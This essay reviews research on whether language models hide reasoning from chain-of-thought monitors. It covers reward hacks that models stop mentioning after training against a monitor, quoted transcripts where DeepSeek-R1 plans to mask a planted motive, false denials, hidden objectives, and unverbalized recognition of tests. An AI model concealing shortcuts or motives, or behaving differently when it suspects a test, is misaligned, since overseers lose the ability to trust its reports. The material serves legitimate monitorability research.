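Here f is the function the network computes, and C ranges over circuits that compute f without being enormously larger than the network. The size limit excludes a circuit that looks up its answer in a table of all possible answers. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth the model can reach between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the pieces of text.

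Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how many operations Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, can perform in sequence between one token (a small piece of text) and the next. The limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the limit, whereas each token the model writes lets it run through all its layers again.

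Other designs would remove much of this limit. In a recurrent network, which carries internal numbers forward from one piece of text to the next, opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model fed its activations back to itself instead of writing words, each unwritten step would add the depth of its full stack of layers. A model with an unreadable memory that lasted between conversations would have no fixed limit.

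These are limits on what a design allows, so they don't measure how much unwritten work a trained model does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding which points are readable takes judgement. But the idea helps to sort omissions by how many consecutive steps the missing reasoning takes. A long derivation may have to pass through the text in some form, while "The colleague says C, so C" takes so few steps that no ordinary transformer would need to write it down. Even when a model needs its chain of thought, it can leave out some influences, as Bürger and colleagues found with the thyroid diagnoses.

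Models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. The AI Security Institute had models answer mathematics problems without any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. The best of the earlier models had solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical paper (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

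Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced part of models' ability to reason without a chain of thought to better prediction of text. They measured prediction by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces of text. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some changes of architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that sends its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. If the report is right, each loop would add to the model's opaque depth.

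Developers aim for lower perplexity when they train a model to predict text, so the resulting gaps in the chain of thought needn't reflect any pressure to hide things. The more often a model would omit a step innocently, the weaker the omission is as evidence of withholding. Suppose a model that is withholding a certain step omits it 90 percent of the time, while a model that isn't withholding it omits it 20 percent of the time, because it usually needs to write the step down. The omission is then 4.5 times as likely if the model is withholding the step, so seeing it would raise a 5 percent suspicion to about 19 percent. If a newer model rarely needs to write the step down and innocently omits it 60 percent of the time, the same omission would raise that 5 percent suspicion to only about 7 percent.

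But a model that can reason more without writing can also withhold reasoning more easily, since it can hide a step and still use it only if it can do that step unwritten. So as models improve, developers have more reason to worry about deliberate withholding in general, but they learn less from any particular gap in the written reasoning.

### When training penalizes what the model writes

Researchers can also change a model's training and see what disappears from its written reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied reward hacks in programming tasks. These are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the job, such as getting the tests to pass without solving the problem. The researchers used GPT-4o to check a stronger model's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking. It caught far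 more reward hacks than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so a model lost points when its chain of thought revealed a shortcut. A little of this training made models behave better. With too much, models kept taking shortcuts but stopped revealing their intentions in the chain of thought.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi concluded from this that developers should train on the result they want and never on the text they use to detect misbehaviour. Training on that text would quickly make it useless for detection.

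Google measured the effect of breaking that rule in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), using a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. The reward in that run depended partly on the chain of thought. Cheng quotes the results. During training, vocabulary associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the chain of thought, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where grading excluded the chain of thought, mentions stayed roughly constant. Grading the chain of thought therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although the comparison involves only two runs.

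The 61 percent figure measures how often certain words appeared, not how many shortcuts the model admitted to. If the rise in telltale signs means the model took 26 percent more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of those 126, it mentioned about 80, down only slightly from about 89, and took about 46 without mentioning them, up from about 11. Most shortcuts therefore still left some trace in the text, but the model wrote much less about them.

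Even a developer who follows thezvi's rule can produce this kind of silence. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori and colleagues penalized models only for what they wrote in their outputs, not in their chains of thought. The chains of thought still became less revealing, and the researchers identified two reasons. The same model writes both, so habits learned in the output can carry over to the chain of thought. The output also depends on the chain of thought, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely, and training reinforces both.

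Carry-over is a little surprising given the CoT-Control result, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions well in its answers but hardly ever in its chain of thought. But following a new instruction differs from repeating a style that training has rewarded many times. A model might repeat such a style in both its answers and its chain of thought, and still be bad at following new instructions in its chain of thought.

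### Did the model learn to hide, or lose certain sentences?

These models arguably learned to hide their shortcuts, since they kept the behaviour that the grader penalized and dropped the words that revealed it. A person who did this would be concealing something. Capable models have also been trained on a great deal of text about examiners, auditors and people who fool them, so they may already represent what a grader would object to. Training might build on that representation more easily than it could weaken hundreds of separate phrases. In that case, the model would leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning because of how it expects the grader to respond, and the omission would be deliberate.

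Alternatively, the model may have learned a habit of not mentioning the shortcut, as monkeys may learn to hold back near a dominant animal. This explanation assumes much less about the model. If mentioning a shortcut lowers the score and using it raises the score, training will make the model mention the shortcut less often without making it use the shortcut less, whether or not the model represents a reader.

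Google's figures are compatible with this kind of undirected loss, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose phrases about shortcuts turn up at random, with an average of m per shortcut. The share of shortcuts with no such phrase is then e^(−m), so a share of 11.2 percent means m is about 2.2. Deleting 61 percent of the phrases at random, regardless of the reader or the shortcut, lowers the average to about 0.85 and leaves about 43 percent of shortcuts with no phrase. Mentions in real text come in clusters, which would make that share smaller, and Google's figure was 36.4 percent. The calculation can't show that the model lost its phrases this way, but it shows that the share of unmentioned shortcuts could more than triple without the model deciding to stay silent about any of them.

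Training can also make a chain of thought unreadable when the model has nothing to hide. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* sorts rewards by whether they conflict with clear reasoning, are unrelated to it or support it. In one experiment, a model had to keep track of coin flips under a length penalty, which conflicted with writing out each step. The model began abbreviating so heavily that readers could no longer tell what it was tracking. Training didn't penalize mentioning the coins, so the model wasn't abbreviating to hide them from a grader.

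A penalty might change how the model works as well as what it writes. If the shortcut is simple, the model may stop planning it in words and just take it. Its chain of thought would then omit the plan because the plan no longer exists in a form the model could report. This becomes more plausible as models get better at working without writing. A researcher who assumed that the old sentences must still be somewhere inside the model would then be wrong.

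The silent shortcuts are still a problem for a developer who relies on the text. But the results so far don't show that the model hides them deliberately, because the simpler account explains the results equally well. Evidence that the model also leaves out reasoning the reader would object to in cases where the penalized sentences never occurred would support the claim of deliberate hiding.

### An experiment that could separate them

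A researcher could train a model on programming tasks that allow two shortcuts, such as writing code that handles only the test inputs and copying a finished solution from another folder. The training would penalize mentions of the test inputs but not mentions of copying. The researcher would then give the model new tasks and vary whether the reader objects to shortcuts or has approved them, because the two explanations predict different results.

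| Shortcut the model takes | Reader's attitude | If it lost certain sentences | If it withholds deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling only the test inputs | Objects | Omits it | Omits it |
| Handling only the test inputs | Approves | Omits it | Mentions it |
| Copying a solution | Objects | Mentions it | Omits it |
| Copying a solution | Approves | Mentions it | Mentions it |

Existing experiments have mostly tested the case in the first row, where the predictions agree because the reader objects and training penalized mentions of the shortcut. Testing with an approving reader is probably better. A model that has learned not to write about test inputs may avoid mentioning anything that sounds like cheating, and so omit the copying too without considering the reader. But even this broader habit gives it no reason to start mentioning the test inputs once the reader has approved them.

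Approval could have side effects of its own. A shortcut that the reader allows is hardly a shortcut any more, and the model may describe it as an ordinary part of the job. The researcher should therefore give the same prompts to a second model with identical training except for the penalty, and compare how far each one's omissions depend on the reader:

Effect of the penalty on observer dependence = D(penalized) − D(unpenalized)

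Suppose the unpenalized model omits the shortcut 20 percent of the time when the reader objects and 15 percent when the reader approves. If the penalized model's rates are 60 and 55 percent, D, the difference between the two rates, is 0.05 for both models. The penalty has made omission far more common but no more dependent on the reader, as would happen if training had simply removed sentences about the shortcut. If the penalized model's rates are 60 and 20 percent, its D is 0.40, and the penalty has made omission depend more on how the prompt describes the reader. The model might have learned only to react to words like "objects", so the prompts should convey the reader's attitude in several ways that never appeared in training.

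Both models would also have to take the shortcut often enough under every condition. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is a useful precedent for the training. The researchers taught models to acknowledge some misleading cues, then used reinforcement learning in settings with other cues they had held back. Holding some cues back matters here too, because how a model treats a cue it has practised on can't show whether it learned a phrase or something more general.

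Reversing the damage is another way to investigate it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone reads the chain of thought C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty afterwards. The reward needs no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative for different reasons, one because it had been trained against a monitor. All three became easier to monitor.

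The extra training may have taught the model trained against a monitor to report something it couldn't report before, so its success doesn't show that the model had been withholding the information all along. An easy repair doesn't settle the question either, since new rewards could overwrite a habit or remove a motive. A more informative follow-up would tell the repaired model, in words that neither round of training used, that its reader will penalize any shortcut it admits to. If the old omissions came back for that reader but not for an approving one, the model probably kept some representation of what readers object to, and the repair changed only when the model acts on that representation.

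## Asking the model afterwards what influenced it

Hint experiments mostly record what a model mentions unprompted, but a researcher can also ask it directly. Suppose a researcher asks the model that switched its answer to C whether the colleague's opinion affected it, and the model writes "No, I relied only on the chemistry." A false denial is a lie only if the speaker has access to the truth, and a model that the clue merely nudged would not. So although the denial seems more damning than silence, because it addresses the point the model left out, it could still be sincere. People make sincere false denials of this kind quite often.

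### Shoppers who denied the real cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

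Admissions can be just as unreliable. In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs but explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide". When asked specifically whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third said they probably had. But for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the researchers estimated had been influenced.

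Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, which an outsider could do equally well. Even a correct self-report may therefore be only a good guess. Nisbett and Wilson tested their explanation by having participants read about a job applicant, rate her, and say how details such as a spilled cup of coffee had affected their ratings. Outsiders who hadn't read the application guessed the effects. For ratings of intelligence, both groups were almost perfectly accurate. For ratings of how likeable she was, the participants' reports correlated negatively with the real effects (−0.31) but strongly with the outsiders' guesses (0.89).

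They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Those denials would have been deliberate concealment, but they would have sounded the same as sincere ones.

### What a speaker can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people can report information they attended to, if someone asks soon enough and in the right way. They generally can't report steps that ran automatically, such as when they recognize something or use a well-practised skill.

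Whether people report what influenced them can depend on how they are asked. In experiments on memory for word pairs, students learned a pair more easily if earlier lists had supplied a word linking the two. Researchers who questioned students informally found no sign that they knew about the links, and concluded that the links were unconscious. In 1966, Dean and Martin instead showed students each word again and asked what had come to mind. Most reported using at least one linking word. A group that practised the list ten more times reported fewer, presumably because the links had become automatic.

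Ericsson and Simon replied that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had asked participants for information they never had. In some, participants had to explain why they behaved differently from people in another condition, although their own thinking had included no such comparison. The question about the colleague has the same fault, because the clue's effect is a difference between runs with it and runs without it, and the model has access only to its current run. It would be better to ask the model what it considered when it chose between C and D.

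Pressing for an answer can produce a false one. Ericsson and Simon mention a boy who could tell from patterns whether he was about to win a game, but said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed. When the experimenters insisted, he gave a wrong description.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues instead that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could accurately describe comparing the fabrics without knowing that their position had affected the comparison. Likewise, a model might accurately describe its chemical reasoning but wrongly deny that the colleague influenced it.

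### Planting a reason in the chain of thought

A model's false denial is harder to excuse if the real reason is written in its own chain of thought. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues created this situation with a method called Thought Injection. They asked three open models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that models almost always included, such as Einstein.

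In some runs, the researchers inserted a first-person passage into the chain of thought, telling the model to leave that item out. The reason given was hatred of humans in the "extreme" version and something milder in the "plausible" version, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The researchers ran each combination of list, model and condition 100 times, including a condition with no inserted passage, and collected 45,000 samples in total.

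Without a passage, the model mentioned the usual item more than 99 percent of the time. After inserting a passage, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. They counted a reply as an acknowledgement only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The table shows percentages.

| Model | Left the item out (extreme) | Acknowledged the reason (extreme) | Left the item out (plausible) | Acknowledged the reason (plausible) |
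|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6 | 5.1 | 56.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9 | 17.9 | 92.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2 | 1.0 | 86.1 | 14.2 |

Some of these rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question only when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-up replies, one for every run with a planted passage. If they did ask every time, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain an omission it hadn't made. Its rate of 35.3 percent for the plausible passage could then be as high as 63 percent when counting only the runs in which it followed that passage. Its rate for the extreme passage would still be only about 7 percent.

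Qwen3-235B comes close to passing the test of selectivity. The two passages influenced its answers almost equally, but it acknowledged the plausible one about four times as often. However, it could have done so without drawing on either passage. A model that invents a reason for leaving Coca-Cola off a list may well give sugar, the reason planted in the plausible passage, but is very unlikely to give hatred of humans, the reason planted in the other.

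The study's control has the same weakness. Its planted reason was an obvious fact, such as that Newton lived before the 20th century, and all three models gave it more than 95 percent of the time. The scoring could therefore detect an acknowledgement, but anyone could have guessed the reason. A better control would show the list and the question to a different model and count how often it happened to give the planted reason.

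To test whether the models were only avoiding hateful language, Hao and colleagues replaced hatred with a wish to deceive humans. Acknowledgement stayed between 2.8 and 19.6 percent. A narrow habit of avoiding hate speech is therefore unlikely to explain the low rates, but a broader habit of not repeating anything disreputable still could.

In an example about American presidents, the researchers also compared putting the hateful passage in the user's message with putting it in the chain of thought. When it was in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 left out Abraham Lincoln and explained that the user had told it to. When it was in the chain of thought, the model gave historical reasons instead. So the model could state the cause when the user already knew it. But moving the passage also changed whose idea it seemed to be, and following a user's instruction is easy to admit.

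### Two explanations for leaving out Einstein

Two of DeepSeek-R1's transcripts show that a model can arrive at a false explanation in very different ways. In both, the prompt said that the user couldn't see the model's chain of thought without permission, and the planted passage gave hatred of humans as the reason for omitting Einstein.

The first contains the line "But the user must never know", quoted earlier. When the user asked about Einstein, the model recalled the resentment of humanity in its chain of thought and planned an answer that would sound objective "while masking my true motive". It then answered that Einstein's main work came early in the century and that the list favoured later pioneers. If the written plan shaped that answer, the model concealed its motive and did not just withhold it. But the planted passage had encouraged this by calling the omission "my own decision"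 and distinguishing it from what the user had asked for.

In the second transcript, the model noted while writing the list that the user wouldn't see its thoughts about omitting Einstein. But when the user asked about him, the model's chain of thought didn't mention hatred or hiding anything. There the model called the list "intentionally provocative", and in its answer it presented the omission as a way to offer a different perspective on scientific achievement.

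Hao and colleagues interpret this as concealment that the model had described to itself in harmless terms. They may be right, and a monitor looking for an explicit plan to deceive would miss this kind of concealment. But a model that believed its chain of thought was private had little reason to put a cover story there. It may instead have looked at its list and made up a plausible reason for it, much as the shoppers did. The earlier remark about what the user would see is some evidence against this innocent explanation, but it doesn't show that the model was still using the planted reason when it replied.

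### Four criteria for a self-report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria for deciding whether a model's description of its internal state demonstrates introspection.

- It must be accurate.
- It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description.
- The link between state and description must be internal, so a model can't just infer the state from text it has already written.
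- The model must have registered the state before describing it. If researchers stimulate the concept of love, a model might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognized anything beforehand.

If the model admits that the colleague swayed it, the admission is accurate if the clue changed the answer. To check whether the admission is grounded, researchers could weaken the clue's effect inside the model without changing the prompt, and see whether the model makes the admission less often. If the chain of thought already says "the colleague teaches this course, so C is probably right", the admission fails the third criterion because the model could have read it there. The acknowledgements in Thought Injection fail for the same reason. They can show that a model is candid about a written record, but not that it can introspect.

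A false denial fails the first criterion whether the model is ignorant or lying, but grounding can help distinguish the two. If the model denies the influence equally often whether or not the clue affected it, its denials probably don't depend on any state that carries the influence. If it denies the influence more firmly when the clue did affect it, some information about the effect is reaching the reply, so ignorance is a poor explanation.

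Lindsey tested introspection by adding patterns representing particular concepts to a model's activations, then asking whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, now an older model, detected and named the concept in only about 20 percent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A "no" from that model was therefore weak evidence that no concept had been injected, and even weaker evidence that the model was hiding something.

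### Training models to confess

A model may also deny a lapse because training has penalized admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered, a system message prompted it to write a separate report. The model had to list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether the answer had followed each one, and mention any uncertainties. A grader rewarded the report only for honesty, and the report's contents did not affect the reward for the answer.

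On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That average appears to be a share of all cases, including those without a violation. If the model broke instructions in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22 percent of its violations.

OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confusion, such as the model not realizing that it had made a mistake. It also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The model's answers increasingly exploited the grader, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a true account with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent false one. That is plausible when the evidence is in the transcript, but it gives less reason to expect accurate confessions about nudges, which leave the grader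 nothing to check.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025), published at about the same time, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. It then gave the models a hidden objective to complete without getting caught. Questioning the trained models detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The original model lied under the same conditions and scored 0. The trained models revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details of their hidden objectives.

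Learning to admit factual mistakes can't have taught the models those details, so they must have got them from the task. This makes the original model's denials much more suspicious than the shoppers'. But that model had been instructed to pursue the objective covertly, so it may have lied out of obedience rather than its own tendency to hide things.

### When an admission comes too late

An admission shows that a model can state something now, but the model may not have represented it earlier. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its first sentence "(12)", although it had 11 words, and later confessed that it hadn't kept to the pattern. It could have discovered this by recounting the words afterwards. But its original chain of thought included the line "We should approximate but may not be exact", which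 suggests it already knew it might miss the pattern. Without that line, the confession would fit an honest miscount equally well.

Models can also claim to have done things they didn't do. Shkolnikov's models named secret choices they had never made, and Lindsey induced false claims of intention. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant the word and make up a reason. Adding the pattern after the word didn't have a similar effect. The claim therefore depended on the model's earlier activations, but it was still false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

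It is better to ask while the model is still working. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people might report more accurately if interrupted during a mental process, but thought this was too artificial to teach us much about everyday life. With a language model, a researcher can copy the text after any sentence, question the model in the copy, and let the original continue uninterrupted.

In the chemistry example, the researcher could ask copies of the model at each point which considerations currently favour C. As in the test of ability to report, they should do the same with questions where the colleague's line has no effect. If copies credit the colleague more often when the line matters, and do so before the chain of thought has argued for C, the model could probably have reported the influence at that point. If this difference appears only once the answer is complete, a model that later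 admits the influence is more likely to be inferring it from the text.

### A leakage test for models

Children who deny peeking at a toy often reveal that they did by naming it. In a similar-looking trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into a model, which wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection may have caused the model to write "ocean" without recognizing anything, so a leakage test for models should use questions that require the denied information, not just a word associated with it.

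Suppose a model answers 20 exam questions and has access to a folder containing a stolen answer key. The researcher adds a note to the key that question 7 has been withdrawn. If the model later denies opening the key, the researcher asks which answer it would skip if it could check only 19 of them. A model that hadn't seen the note would have no special reason to choose question 7. If the model chooses it far more often than in runs without the note, it has the information it denies having. The researcher would still need the test of use to show that the key affected its answers.

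The colleague's opinion needs a different question, because it is in the prompt for anyone to read. What the model denies is that the opinion mattered. The researcher could ask which option another copy would choose without the colleague's line, and count how often the model predicts a different answer from its own. A different model should read the same transcript and make the same prediction, to show how much an outsider could infer. The same model wouldn't be a suitable outsider if it received the text in the same form, because it would compute the same activations again. The amount of leakage is then:

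Leakage = (M₁ − M₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

M₁ is how often the model predicts a different answer on questions where the line mattered, and M₀ is the same rate on questions where the line made no difference. O₁ and O₀ are the outsider's corresponding rates. If the model's rates are 60 and 20 percent and the outsider's are 30 and 20 percent, leakage is 30 percentage points. The model would then have information about its own susceptibility that the outsider couldn't get from the transcript, even though the model had denied being influenced.

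Leakage would rule out ignorance but wouldn't prove concealment. Like some of the children, the model might not connect the second question with its denial. The researcher could tell the model that someone will use its answers to check the denial, and see whether the leakage stops. If it does, that would be evidence that the model adjusts its answers to fit its denial, though the warning might also make it more cautious in general.

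Multiple-choice questions about the contents of the key would give clearer evidence. A model that hadn't seen the key would get about 10 of 40 four-option questions right by guessing, and would get two or fewer right only about once in 1,000 attempts. A score that low would suggest that the model was using information from the key to avoid the right answers. The researcher would first have to give the same questions to models without the key, in case the wording of the right answers makes models less likely to choose them.

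## Evidence from inside the model

A model's answers to questions are still text that the model produced. Researchers can also measure its activations, which could in principle show whether the model that switched its answer to C had represented the colleague's opinion as a reason, even if it never mentions the colleague. But every tool for interpreting activations can give wrong results.

### Three ways to read activations

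The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect activations from two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as prompts that mention a test and matching prompts that don't. One common method is to average the activations in each set and subtract:

v = mean(a | test) − mean(a | no test)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new activation, researchers multiply each of its numbers by the corresponding number in v and add up the products. A high score means the activation resembles those from the test prompts.

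Researchers check a probe on texts they didn't use to build it. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The main danger is that the two sets of texts differ in some other way. If all the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others aren't, the probe may only detect that format. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

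With a probe, researchers decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns its own list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is. Most f values are zero. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "security bypass". They can check the label by strengthening or weakening the feature and watching what the model does. But the label is a human or automated judgement and may be too broad or too narrow. The list may also have no feature for the relevant concept, so not finding one is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model's computation.

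A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead of scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and describes it in a few short passages. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which the researchers measured as the fraction of variance explained:

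FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The descriptions could have been a private code between the two copies, so the researchers reworded them, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

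The descriptions still contain made-up claims. For a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, the verbalizer quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims were right more often when they concerned a text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at neighbouring positions rather than appearing at only one.

Those checks work for claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, but not for a claim that the model was worried about getting caught. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could guess what a model would be thinking in that situation instead of reading it from the activation. Its training may have encouraged such guessing, because the training began with summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a text.

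### Recognizing a test without writing so

Most research on unwritten thoughts concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Developers worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test than it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is also convenient to study because researchers know which prompts came from tests.

A model may recognize more tests while mentioning fewer of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 brought up the possibility of a test unprompted 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. These figures don't show what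 the model recognized during the task, because it may have worked out the answer only when asked.

Researchers can apply natural language autoencoders to the task itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The figure was under 1 percent for real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. It was 16 percent in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

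These percentages don't measure how often the model believed it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description suggested awareness. If each description had an independent 0.6 percent chance of meeting that standard, about 26 percent of transcripts would be counted. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, it detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it.

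Comparisons between conditions are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned tests more often when they added a direction for evaluation awareness to the model's activations, and less often when they subtracted it. They also made prompts more realistic, for example by turning a formal chemistry question into a message from someone puzzling over a lab result. In all eleven tests they rewrote, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

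The descriptions track something related to tests, but that may not be a belief about being tested. Some of the descriptions for SWE-bench named the benchmark, but a model can recognize a familiar kind of problem without concluding that it is being tested, just as a student can recognize an old exam question while revising at home.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes to compare what six open-weight models represented with what they wrote. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that contrasted wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At its best layer, every model's probe distinguished test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies contained no sign that it suspected a test. The probe's score for a prompt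 also correlated only weakly with whether the model wrote about being tested (below 0.19 in every model).

That correlation is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because so few replies mentioned a test. In Qwen3-32B, which had the highest correlation, about 5 percent did. Even if all of those replies had come from the prompts with the highest probe scores, the rank correlation would have been only about 0.39. But in four of the six models, random directions did at least as well as the probe, so the probe didn't help predict what those models would write.

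Heidari and colleagues built the probes from closely matched prompts but tested them on benchmark questions and real conversations, which also differ in topic, style and length. The probes' AUROC may partly reflect those differences.

### A model whose unwritten recognition leaves a mark

To check these tools properly, researchers need cases where they know what the model recognized but didn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues created such cases by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognized a test. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that did this, and then on chains of thought from which another model had removed any mention of tests or the symbol.

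The training mostly worked. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of chains of thought that discussed the possible purpose of a test fell from 14 to 0.5 percent. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the model added the symbol 99.7 percent of the time, though 17 percent of its chains of thought still described the prompt as a test question. The model's use of the symbol depended on more than the format of the question. On HarmBench, it used the symbol 5 percent of the time by default, 94.3 percent when the prompt announced an evaluation, and never when the prompt ruled one out.

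The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used probes, a "Jacobian lens" (which estimates what words an activation makes the model likely to write), and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). They built these tools on the original model, so the tools had no information about the symbol's new meaning. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each tool, measured just before the model began its reasoning.

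| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No tool did well on all four sets, even though the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results. The BBH scores also overstate how well the tools did, because the first word of the prompt was almost enough to predict the symbol there. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders.

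But the scoring may explain part of the tools' poor results. The trained model used the symbol mostly for exam-like questions and seldom for harmful requests, although the original model had sometimes written that such requests looked like safety tests. If a probe correctly detected that the model suspected a safety test, it would still have counted as wrong whenever the model didn't add the symbol.

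On every set except BBH, one probe's direction predicted the symbol no better than chance. Yet when the researchers added that direction to the model's activations, use of the symbol on HarmBench rose from 5 to about 41 percent. Subtracting it reduced the rate to almost zero. A direction can therefore influence a model's behaviour even if its strength in the unmodified activations predicts that behaviour poorly.

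The trained model is a good example of a model that has information without deliberately withholding it. Training removed mentions of recognizing a test from its chain of thought, but its answer still signals that recognition to anyone who knows the code. Even a perfect tool for reading the model's internals would show only that it had recognized a test, not why it hadn't written that down.

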